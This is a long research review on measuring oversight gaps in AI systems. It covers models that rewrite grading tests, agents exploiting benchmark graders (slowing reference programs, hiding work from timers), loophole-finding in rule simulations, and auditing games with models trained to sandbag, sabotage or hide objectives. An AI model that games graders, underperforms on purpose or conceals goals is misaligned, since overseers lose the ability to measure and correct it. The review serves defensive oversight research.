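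A random split tests whether oversight works on other exploits of the same kinds. To test oversight on unfamiliar kinds, the experimenter can keep a whole category secret, such as every leak in the data.

Existing experiments have produced both narrow and broad improvements. The coding tasks with the planted folder tested instructions, not training. Naming the flaw nearly eliminated hacking in most models, while the general request only halved it. In *Countdown-Code*, penalising detected hacks during training also reduced hacking on two other coding benchmarks, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on the other. This result is closer to the third row of the table than to the first.

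### Hacking that returned during training

The timing of measurements matters as well. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, permission to rewrite the tests that graded their code. Nobody prompted them to use it. The models trained on medium and hard programming problems for 200 steps, and the same three phases appeared with each of five random seeds:

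1. For about ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests but failed, because their own solutions couldn't pass the new tests either.
2. Until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success.
3. After that, they replaced the tests with print statements that always passed, and this soon dominated.

A study that stopped at step 20 would have recorded a decline in hacking and might have reported a converging gap. Logging attempts separately from successes would have helped, since many attempts in the first phase earned no reward.

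Wu and Tang suspected that the models went back to hacking because honest solutions earned too little reward. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never went back to hacking, though Llama still did. When they limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, both models went back sooner. A developer who makes the honest task harder could therefore reopen an oversight gap without changing the overseer.

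By the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of test problems and Llama hacked 78.9%. Without access to the tests, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% and Llama solved 1.9%, compared with 15.2% and 6.8% for versions that had never been able to rewrite the tests during training.

The best remedy used the models' internal activations. Wu and Tang compared activations on sentences about taking shortcuts with those on matched sentences about doing the work properly, and used the difference as a shortcut score. Lowering the reward when this score was above average cut the final hacking rate to 24.9% and 15.1%, while a penalty based on an AI judge left it at 31.6% and 23.6%. The experiment contained only one exploit, so it can't show whether either remedy would reduce the use of a secret one. Wu and Tang emphasize that giving the models write access to the grader was a deliberate stress test, not a typical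 set-up.

### How closely planted flaws resemble real ones

A planted exploit may be so obvious that it amounts to an invitation, so experimenters can vary how well they hide it. In the text games, Roth and colleagues used six levels of concealment, from telling the model where the solution file was to encrypting the file and storing the key elsewhere. Models used the exploit less when it was better hidden. In the o3 experiments, the late version still followed the hint after the experimenters translated it into an extremely obscure programming language.

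The model may also have no reason to think the shortcut is forbidden. In one coding run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the planted solution, told the user and offered to redo the work without it. The run is logged as a hack. It would be more informative to record separately whether the model opened the file, used its contents and disclosed this.

Suspicion of a trap could bias the results in either direction. A model that recognises a test may behave well because somebody is watching, or cheat because nothing real is at stake. According to *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the released o3 exploited the hint less partly because it had become better at spotting traps. If that happens during an experiment, the model uses the secret exploits less while its behaviour elsewhere stays the same, and the result looks like convergence.

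Experimenters can measure how easily models recognise their tasks as tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, and within each company's models the newest did best. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compares test scenarios with real use of a coding agent inside the UK's AI Security Institute, and separates what models can recognise when asked from what they mention unprompted. Experimenters who plant exploits could usefully also show the model the same task with and without the flaw. If only the flawed version looks like a test, the flaw is giving it away. Repeating the check after every round would show whether recognition rises as exploit use falls.

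Coverage is harder to fix, because the designer can plant only flaws that somebody has imagined. The log for the coding tasks doesn't record any other kind of cheat, so Roth and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds. Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1970s, when they added known bugs to programs to estimate how many real ones testers had missed. If testers find 80 of 100 planted bugs and 40 real ones, the estimate is 50 real bugs, 10 of them still hidden. This assumes real bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, and a secret set of exploits depends on a similar assumption.

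Basing exploits on real incidents makes that assumption more plausible. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) documents models exploiting bugs in scoring code and subverting task set-ups, and the 331 hackable environments in *Terminal Wrench* supply more examples. An experimenter could plant older incidents as shown exploits and keep the most recent ones secret, to imitate how new flaws come to light. Simulating ordinary use can also turn up failures nobody planned for. OpenAI's *predicting llm safety before release by simulating deployment* recommends this partly because prepared test suites may be too narrow. But a simulation does not automatically log unknown exploits, so somebody has to recognise each one before it can be added to the planted set.

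## Repeated patching, tested with attacks the patcher never saw

The designer of a planted exploit knows where the flaw is. To look for flaws that nobody knows about, developers can have an AI agent attack a grader, fix whatever it exploits, and repeat. The patched grader will resist the attacks it was patched against, so its record against them is only a proxy score. The gold measure is the attack success rate on attacks the patcher never saw, which is the share of those attacks that pass the grader without doing the task.

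### How the hacker-fixer loop works

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, built a patching loop from three AI agents. A normal round has three steps:

1. The hacker tries to pass the grader without doing the task. It gets three attempts and can read summaries of its earlier failures. If all three fail, the task counts as robust and the loop stops.
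2. The fixer edits a copy of the grader to block the exploit. It can also mark the hacker's work as an honest solution, in which case nothing changes.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the edited grader replaces the old one. If it fails, the fixer sees what went wrong and tries again in the next round.

One repair is rarely enough, because a task can have several unrelated flaws, and fixing one leaves the others. In one task, agents had to set up a virtual display for a test server. They found three ways to pass without doing so: faking the software packages, the running process, or the program that reports the screen's resolution.

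A weak hacker finds more exploits when it can read the grader's source code and when fixers working on different tasks share their repairs. On one task, the score was the speed of the agent's program relative to a reference program. Hackers with the source code twice found a way to slow down the reference program, and in one case the reported speed-up was nearly 94,000 times. No agent found it in 49 attempts without the source code.

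### KernelBench and the honest pass rate

In KernelBench, agents write code for graphics processors that must give correct results and run faster than a reference version. Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on the 100 tasks at its easiest level, with Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer. The tasks share one grader, so they used the version from a single task for the evaluation.

For the held-out attacks, the researchers collected 15 exploit strategies from public reports. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro tried each about nine times, which produced 133 known attacks. It also made 49 attacks without hints and 49 honest attempts. The researchers scored this same set of submissions with each round's grader, so any change in the rates comes from the grader.

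To save money, the researchers replaced the solver with KernelBench's fixed reference solutions. These never use the standard tool for compiling custom code, although the task instructions demonstrate it, so the loop did not detect that the fixers had blocked that tool. After the run, the researchers had a fixer relax two overly strict checks and applied the same changes to the graders from other rounds.

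| Grader | Known attacks that succeed | Attacks without hints that succeed | Honest solutions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Round 2, relaxed | 17% | 2% | 98% |
| Round 5, relaxed | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Round 5, raw | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 8, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Round 8, raw | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The raw grader at round 5 rejected every honest solution. It looks far safer than the relaxed one, but most of its resistance to Gemini's attacks came from the checks that also blocked honest work. This may also explain why the relaxed rates rise between rounds 2 and 5, since the round 5 grader had little else to stop the attacks once those checks were gone.

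An attack success rate therefore needs the honest pass rate beside it. A rough way to combine them is to ask what a grader would achieve by becoming stricter with everybody:

Attack success expected from strictness alone = original attack success × (current honest pass rate ÷ original honest pass rate)

For the raw grader at round 8, this gives 62% × 0 ÷ 98, or 0%, which matches the observed rate, so that result is no evidence that the patches can tell cheating from honest work. For the relaxed grader, strictness alone would have left the rate at 62%, so the observed 0% is due to the patches singling out attacks. The formula assumes that extra strictness affects cheats and honest solutions equally, so it is a baseline for comparison, not a correction.

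The honest solutions should come from more than one model. At round 11, a fixer tested its changes, found that the compiling tool no longer worked, and partly fixed the problem. Gemini's honest pass rate on the raw grader rose to 94%, but Claude Opus 4.7's reached only 22%, because Opus tends to write programs in a style that another strict check still blocked. By round 13, the fixer had re-imported the old checks from the shared pool, and both rates were back to 0%.

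### False signals that patching is finished

In the simplest version of the loop, the hacker had no access to the source code and nothing was shared between tasks. The loop stopped at round 2 because the hacker had failed three times in a row. The grader was then robust by the loop's rule, but 52% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's known attacks still worked. The patches had no measurable effect against Claude Opus 4.7. Its known attacks succeeded 44% of the time and its attacks without hints 61% of the time, the same rates as with the original grader.

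When a hacker gives up, it has reached the limit of its own search. Hackers with more information kept the loop running longer and left fewer flaws behind. When the hacker had the source code but there was no sharing, the loop ended at round 8, and 2% of Gemini's known attacks still worked.

In the main run, by contrast, the held-out rate reached zero at round 8, but the hacker was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds. Flaws remained that the public attacks did not expose, so a team watching only the held-out rate would have stopped too early. Zero successes in a limited sample also cannot rule out a low success rate. To keep such a test useful, the team would need to add new attacks as people discover them and keep them hidden from the fixers.

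The same caution applies to *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduces an automated attacker called BenchJack and tests it on ten popular benchmarks. After one round of patches, the original exploits almost never worked, but when BenchJack attacked again, its success rate had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds of patching brought the rate below 10% on those four, and to zero on two of them.

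But Wang and colleagues continued only with the benchmarks where the first patches had held. They also measured the final rates with BenchJack, the attacker used in the loop, so the zeros mean only that BenchJack found nothing more. It had also found nothing more at round 2 on KernelBench, and that signal proved false.

### A smaller improvement on Terminal Bench

Terminal Bench tasks are more varied, covering many kinds of command-line work. Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on 77 of them, this time with an AI solver. The known attacks were eight strategies people had devised for hijacking the software a grader depends on.

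| | Original graders | Patched graders |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks that succeed | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks without hints that succeed | 39% | 17% |
| Honest attempts that pass | 76% | 65% |

The last row makes the fall in known attacks less impressive. A grader that had only become stricter with everybody would have cut their success rate to about 43%, which accounts for most of the 11-point improvement. Strictness alone would have left attacks without hints succeeding about 34% of the time, twice the observed rate, so the patches did make the grader better at catching the kinds of cheating that AI agents think of.

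Some of the lost honest solutions were reasonable answers that the fixer hadn't anticipated. One task involved debugging a logistic regression, a simple statistical model. To stop agents from faking the result, the fixer added a check that compared part of the calculation with a reference. The check also rejected solutions that used the common remedy of adding a penalty to keep the model simple, because the penalty changes the calculation.

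Averages over attempts also don't show how many tasks remain open to attack. Every task was vulnerable to at least one of the eight known strategies before patching, and 92% still were afterwards.

Patching can even help an attacker. When the hacker couldn't read the grader, the success rate of known attacks rose from 51.6% to 56.2% after patching. That rise could be due to chance, but when an AI judge removed honest solutions from the count, the rate rose from 42.9% to 50.7%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this hacker never tried attacks of the known kind, so the fixer didn't block them and added new code that those attacks could exploit.

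### Results against better-informed attackers

The attackers in these tests saw neither the grader's code nor whether their attempts had passed. This setup is realistic for a single evaluation, but a model in reinforcement learning gets a reward after every attempt and can gradually learn what works. Anyone can also read the grader code of public benchmarks.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested patched graders against attackers with different amounts of information. They first moved each grader into a separate container, which received only the files the task was supposed to produce. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair. Every patch had to pass a review, accept known honest solutions, and let a fresh solver complete the task.

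Claude Opus 5 then attacked the saved graders, making three new attempts per task on 102 Terminal Bench tasks:

| Grader | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks without hints | Attacks with hints | Attacks with the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separated, no patches | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Round 2 | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| Round 5 | 91.8% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% |
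| Round 10 | 91.5% | 12.7% | 7.2% | 67.0% |
| Round 15 | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Without hints, the success rate barely moved after round 5. Only two fewer attacks out of 306 succeeded in round 15 than in round 10. This looks like a floor of around 12%, but the success rate for attackers with the grader's code was still falling when the rounds ended. The same series of patches can therefore appear to leave a fixed gap or a shrinking one, depending on what the attacker knows.

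Some of the apparent floor may also come from Luna's limited search. The loop usually stops work on a task once Luna's attacks fail, so later rounds change fewer graders. In one KernelBench task, GPT-5.6 Terra, which played Luna's role there, failed to find another exploit after five successful repairs. Opus 5 then found one that moved the real work to a part of the computer that the timer didn't measure.

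After patching, attacks without hints succeeded at most 1.9% of the time across 53 KernelBench tasks for all three attacking models. When given the grader's code, the same models succeeded 44% to 81% of the time. The 0% success rate that Zhong and colleagues reported for the earlier grader came entirely from attackers without its code, so it isn't good evidence that the grader is safe against a model that can learn how it works.

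The strict checks on patches kept the honest pass rate high. Without them, the success rate of attacks made with access to the grader's code fell further, to 57.5%, but only 71.2% of honest attempts passed. Making the grader stricter overall would have lowered attack success from 99.3% to about 76%, so the patches accounted for only the remaining drop of about 18 points. By the same calculation, they accounted for about 34 points in the version with all the checks, even though its final attack success rate was higher.

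Repeated rounds of patching also worked better than one large repair. Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks on each unpatched grader and had the fixer deal with all of them together. After this single repair, with the same checks on honest work, 83.3% of attacks made with access to the grader's code still succeeded, compared with 63.1% after the full loop. But the full loop cost about six times as much, so the extra effort may explain part of the difference.

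Other studies have counted how often a new attack gets past a fresh patch:

- *P2Patch* (2026), a system for repairing software vulnerabilities, confirmed a way around the current patch in 68 of 163 rounds.
- *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) patched the written criteria that AI judges use for grading. The attacker found another exploit in 247 of 293 first-round cases. After further repairs, the honest answer scored higher than the exploit on 33% of the tasks, up from 0.1%.
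- In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), one AI agent defended software while another kept attacking it. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code.

These rates aren't comparable because the targets and the rules for winning differ. The last study is the harshest test because the attacker continued from round to round and could read the patches. However, rounds from the same session are not independent. A fixed set of attacks doesn't change after a patch, so it is precise for comparing graders but lenient as a measure of safety.

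### Rule systems that kept producing loopholes

The simulations in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* appear to show patching that never catches up. They use SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 reconstruct real regulations as they stood before regulators closed known loopholes, 20 contain invented loopholes, and 20 move those invented loopholes to fictional worlds. In one system, a traveller earns points for reaching a destination cheaply under an airline's ticket rules.

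In each round, the model in training sees the rules, the scoring and all the patches so far, and writes six plans. Gemini 3 Flash works out which actions each plan involves and how many points they earn. It also writes a new rule against each successful loophole, and later plans must obey these rules.

Most runs lasted ten rounds, but the researchers extended five to 100:

| Rule system | Distinct loopholes | Patches | Round with the best score | Pass rate in the last round |
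|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

Loopholes kept accumulating after most scores had levelled off, so the paper concludes that the contest between loopholes and patches "does not converge to stability".

However, a running total of loopholes would rise even if discoveries were becoming rarer, so the number of new loopholes per round is more informative. In most runs, the scores peaked and then declined. If a pass rate of 0% means that no plan in the last round was acceptable, the patches had at least made the rules harder to exploit. Measured by the score a loophole earns, the gap may have been narrowing while the count grew.

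The reward also pushes the model towards novelty. A plan that violates a patch earns nothing. A compliant plan earns between 0.5 and 1.5 depending on its rank among the six, and another 0.5 if it beats the best score so far. Once a patch closes a loophole, the model can earn a reward only with a different approach. This is a good stress test, but it makes a settled outcome unlikely however good the patches are.

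A model wrote those patches, and many left the underlying mechanism intact, as in the drug patent and credit card runs. A lawyer who understood the mechanism might have blocked it with one rule, so the result may apply only to this patcher.

The totals also depend on what counts as a different loophole. For its measures of novelty, the paper discards a plan if its text-similarity score with an earlier plan exceeds 0.9. Under such a rule, an old loophole described in new words can count as a discovery. But one plan can also exploit many loopholes, as with an airline plan that matched nine of the ten historical amendments. The number of distinct plans is therefore a poor measure of the number of distinct loopholes.

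Some loopholes may exist only in the simulator. When the model in training was shown two plans for the same prompt, it could pick the higher-scoring one only 53.7% of the time. The paper takes this as evidence that the model wasn't gaming the simulator's preferences. This evidence is weak, because training reinforces whatever scores well, whether or not the model can predict the score.

A stronger test would be to save the patches after rounds 10, 50 and 100, then train fresh copies of the original model against each set for the same number of rounds. People would then group the loopholes those copies find by mechanism. If patching is converging, the fresh copies should find fewer mechanisms, or less valuable ones, with the later sets. Repeating the experiment with patches written by legal experts would show whether the results reflect the limits of this patcher or of patching in general.

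### When the grader needs a redesign

KernelBench and SocioHack differ less when compared on the same measure. As in SocioHack, the hacker in the KernelBench loop kept finding exploits until the end. KernelBench's zero came from a fixed set of attacks by models that couldn't see the grader, and SocioHack had no such test.

Two differences still suggest that patches will work better on KernelBench. Its goal, correct results in less time, is precise, whereas much of a regulation's purpose is unwritten. Its patches are also code, which can remove an ability altogether, for example by running the submission and the reference program in separate processes. A SocioHack patch is a sentence, which a plan can obey while defeating its purpose.

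KernelBench's shared grader also lets repairs accumulate across tasks. Fixers on 45 tasks contributed 171 changes to the shared pool, and the final grader that Zhong and colleagues evaluated contained repairs from 13 tasks other than its own. Terminal Bench tasks have less in common, so fewer repairs carry over. Each SocioHack rule system accumulates only its own patches.

Patching the grader cannot fix some flaws. One Terminal Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it. Inside the test container, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so no check there can tell whether the agent overwrote the file. Wang and colleagues found a broader version of this problem in benchmarks where the agent and the grader share an environment. A patch can block one way of tampering with the grader, but the agent still has access to the grader.

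Zeng and colleagues compared patching with separation on Terminal Bench. With the original graders, 95.4% of Opus 5's attacks with hints succeeded. Fifteen rounds of patching without separation lowered this only to 82.0%, while separation without patching lowered it to 18.3%. If a gap stops shrinking under repeated patching, developers should try changing what the agent can reach before they conclude that the gap can't shrink further.

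## Blind auditing games

Repairing a grader helps only with flaws that show up in graded work. A model may also have a flaw that rarely shows, such as a loyalty it acts on only in certain conversations, and overseers would have to find it by investigating the model itself. An auditing game measures how well they can do this. It puts the flaw in the model rather than in the environment, as a planted exploit does.

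One group of researchers, the red team, trains a model to have a particular flaw. The result is a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. Another group, the blue team, receives the model without learning what is wrong with it, investigates for a limited time and commits to an answer. A referee then compares the answer with what the red team did. The red team's records are the gold labels, and the oversight gap is a shortfall:

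Miss rate = 100% − share of implanted flaws that the auditors identify

Auditors who know the flaw can test for it directly, choose the tool that happens to reveal it, and stop as soon as they find it. They couldn't do any of this with a real model, whose flaws are unknown, so the blue team must not be told the flaw.

A good game includes benign models, and the referee records how often the auditors accuse them. The miss rate isn't enough by itself, because an auditor who calls every model flawed never misses a flawed one. Including benign models also keeps auditors from knowing in advance that something is wrong. Auditors who know this will keep looking until they find an odd habit, and every language model has some.

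### Four teams and one hidden objective

The best-known game comes from Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The red team invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. The team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited errors it had never been trained to exploit, which suggests it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models. At first the model readily admitted this objective, so the red team trained it to keep the objective secret.

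Four teams investigated the model, but only three could search a sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause.

The three teams with the training data succeeded and the fourth failed. Each successful team made its breakthrough by finding the few training documents that described the reward models' errors. In the fastest team, one researcher needed only 90 minutes, using a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. However, Anthropic later found the same documents through an ordinary search of the training data for text about misbehaving AI. A real flaw might not have a small set of documents that explains it.

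Three successes in four attempts is a rate of 75%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. If Anthropic had added a tool and repeated the game with four new teams, and all four had succeeded, the new interval would run from about 40% to 100%, so the improvement could easily be chance. With four teams in each game, only a jump from no successes to four would pass a standard significance test. Even that result would apply to only one flaw, because all the teams investigated the same model.

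### Games that include benign models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder kind of game at the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. In the final game, the blue team received two sandbaggers and three benign models. The sandbaggers underperformed on certain tests unless their input contained a trigger. The red team could use this trigger to prove that the models had the ability.

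The red team could also add distractor behaviours, which are odd but harmless habits such as switching languages while reasoning. Both benign models and sandbaggers could have them, so an odd habit was not evidence either way.

The blue team estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging, both overall and on each test. To win, it had to assign an overall probability of at least 90% to every sandbagger and no more than 50% to every benign model, and support its accusations with evidence that the referee found clear.

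In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activations. In the second, it had 80 more person-hours and could train the models.

| Model | What it was | Overall credence, first phase | Overall credence, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on one test | 93% | 49% |
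| Maple | Benign, switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model that looked larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Its credences give a finer measure of the change. With sandbaggers counted as 1 and benign models as 0, the mean squared difference between credence and truth fell from 0.63 to 0.45. Access to training therefore helped, but the blue team still did worse than if it had answered 50% for every model, which would have given an error of 0.25.

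Reading transcripts failed because the sandbaggers' mistakes looked like those of a weaker model, while the benign models looked suspicious. Probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, correctly signalled deception in one sandbagger on many tests. But distractor behaviours also triggered the probes, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

Training was the most useful approach. Training on a single worked example of a test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance on that test. Training also sometimes raised benign models' scores, so it is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

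The blue team ran out of time before it could train Oak on the test on which Oak sandbagged. Taylor and colleagues later found that this training would probably have exposed Oak, and that training Yew would have cleared it. They don't count this as strong evidence that the team could have won, because by then they knew where to look. They also say that ten models, including five from a practice game, and one blue team are too few to estimate detection rates.

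### Overt saboteurs and sabotaged research

Auditors do much better when a model does not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to conceal it, and added two benign models. Petri, the automated auditor that Chen and colleagues used for their final audits, generated about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher then had two hours to reach a judgement.

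The researcher classified all five models correctly, with more than 97% confidence that each saboteur was a saboteur and less than 50% confidence that each benign model was one. The chance of getting all five right by coin toss is 1 in 32.

Petri's scores and summary reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but the signal disappeared when the tool averaged across thousands of conversations, many of which contained other misbehaviour. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores. The benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made the game harder than a real audit. However, the saboteurs also damaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, so they were easier to catch.

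In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) asked auditors to inspect research projects instead of models. An expert researcher, playing a misaligned AI, completed 10 safety projects honestly and produced 12 sabotaged versions meant to change the main conclusion. The 25 auditors knew that half of their assignments, on average, would be sabotaged. They had AI assistance, could run experiments, and reported their credences after 30, 60 and 90 minutes.

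This game is one of the few that measured the same audits at several levels of effort, so it shows part of a trajectory. It used AUROC, the chance that an audit of a sabotaged project gave a higher credence in sabotage than an audit of an honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect auditor scores 1.

| Minutes of auditing | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Shortfall from a perfect score | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

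The shortfall appears to shrink slowly, but the 95% interval for the change in AUROC between 30 and 90 minutes runs from −0.13 to 0.24, so 104 audits were too few to establish whether the extra hour helped.

Telling that something is wrong is also easier than saying what. Auditors fully identified the sabotage in 17% of the cases where they encountered it, and for 16 of the 33 flaws, no auditor gave even a partly correct answer. With half credit for partial answers, the average score rose from 21.9% for one audit to 33.9% for the better of two and 47.0% for the best of all the audits of a project. These gains are only available if somebody can tell the correct diagnosis from the wrong ones.

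The best AI auditors probably did better than the human auditors, even though the AIs couldn't run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 had an AUROC of 0.73 and fully identified 32% of the flaws. With only ten projects, though, the intervals for its advantage over the human auditors include zero.

False alarms would be a serious problem in practice. At one threshold, the human auditors flagged 51% of sabotaged projects and 31% of honest ones. If 100 of a developer's 10,000 projects were sabotaged, the same rates would produce 51 correct warnings and 3,069 false ones.

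### Automated auditors make games repeatable

A person can play a particular game only once, because learning the answer spoils it, but an AI agent can start each run with no memory of the previous one. Researchers can therefore repeat a game with an agent many times and change one thing at a time.

Anthropic tried this in 2025 with the model that pleased reward models. A single agent solved the game 13% of the time, and a system that combined the findings of many parallel agents solved it 42% of the time. Another agent, which looked for problems through hundreds of conversations, found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models, though a person still had to review its transcripts. Anthropic had used the hidden-objective game while developing the agents that played it, so they may succeed less often on unfamiliar flaws.

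*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) expanded the approach to 56 models, four for each of 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret political loyalty and inventing citations. The four models combine two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess it.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one additional tool. At the end of each investigation, it could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

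| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, where the model continues a piece of raw text | about 35% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing many different openings | 58.0% |
| Conversations prepared by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Some tools revealed useful evidence when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them separately but did not help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three causes:

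- The agent didn't use the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, it never tried it.
- The tool distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.
- The agent misread the evidence. One tool detected concepts related to test cases in a model that cheated on impossible coding problems, but the agent kept asking general programming questions.

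Adding oversight can therefore widen the gap. It also follows that a tool's standalone results are a poor guide to its value, and that a more capable agent might get more out of the same tools.

Training against confession made a large difference in some cases. The milder version taught the models to imitate answers that kept the secret, and the stricter version also trained them away from answers that revealed it. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training, and 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stricter training. In the hardest group, nine of the 12 additional tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

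These two groups also differ in how the models learned the behaviour, so training against confession can't explain the whole drop. Among models that learned from documents, the stricter training lowered the best tool's success rate only from 86.6% to 82.6%.

AuditBench has no benign models, and ten guesses leave plenty of room for wrong accusations. It measures misses but not false alarms.

### Tracing the gap with a bank of models

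An experimenter can test whether better auditing closes the gap by building a bank of flawed and benign models and giving an auditing agent one more tool at a time. The agent, its time limit and its number of guesses stay the same, so oversight effort, k, is the number of tools. At each step, the experimenter plots the share of flaws the agent misses and the share of benign models it flags as flawed.

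The order in which tools are added affects the curve. Two tools that reveal the same evidence will each look useful when tested alone, but whichever is added second will add little. Running the experiment with several random orders shows how much of a plateau comes from this overlap.

A fixed bank also becomes less informative as people develop tools with it in mind. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a later steering tool that found 83% to 91% of the hidden behaviours in AuditBench's document-trained Llama models, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. The gain could mean that auditing has improved a great deal, or that the tool suits these particular models. Anthropic also reused its original game in *Natural language autoencoders* to test a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text.

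The experimenter therefore needs new models built after the tools exist. One new bank could come from a red team that knows nothing about the tools, and another from a red team that has studied them. Here are some invented results:

| Tools available | Missed, original bank | Missed, new bank, uninformed red team | Missed, new bank, informed red team | Benign models accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
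| Chat | 60% | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| + text completion | 40% | 45% | 55% | 10% |
| + training data search | 25% | 35% | 52% | 12% |
| + activation reader | 15% | 30% | 50% | 22% |

On the original bank, the gap appears to be closing. On the uninformed red team's models, the miss rate falls by 30 points instead of 45, so a third of the apparent improvement does not carry over to new models. Against the informed red team, the gap is still 50% and has almost stopped shrinking. The last tool also nearly doubles the false alarms, so some of its apparent benefit may come from the agent accusing models more readily.

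The uninformed bank is necessary because a tool can fail on new models even when nobody has tried to defeat it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt Anthropic's model from Llama 3.3 70B. Two prompting techniques had revealed information about the original model's secret in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts. Both rates were close to zero on the finished replica, although its training against confession had not targeted either technique.

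Precision depends mainly on the number of flawed models. If the agent either always or never finds a given flaw, the 15-point difference in the last row between the original bank and the uninformed red team's bank has a standard error of about 9 points with 40 models per bank, so it could easily be chance. With 100 per bank, the standard error falls to about 6 points.

### Whether implanted flaws resemble natural ones

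An implanted flaw may be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow topic changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. Agents that could see these changes identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the model. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces. But Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, did not find that mixing reliably made flaws harder to read.

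Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models with seven methods, adjusting the training so that different versions of a quirk appeared about equally often. Even so, how easily tools could detect the quirk varied widely with the training method, the quirk and the underlying model. Quirks were often harder to detect when their examples were part of the model's normal training than when they came in a separate stage afterwards. In an accompanying post, *The model organism lottery*, they recommend using models made in many different ways and drawing no conclusion from any single one.

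Training can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the intended flaw. *Your model organisms might be fried*, a LessWrong post from the research group Arcadia Alignment, reports that many model organisms became less consistent in their preferences and worse at following instructions. Some of AuditBench's smaller models also leaked their training data. In 15.2% of 18,584 responses, they mentioned the fictional AI model or company from the documents used to train their behaviour.

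One of AuditBench's developers replied that the smaller models were trained in a format without reasoning, which probably explained their trouble with it. The developer added that the main results came from the larger Llama models. Another commenter thought the evidence of general damage was weak, but agreed that the flaws were too conspicuous for a difficult audit.

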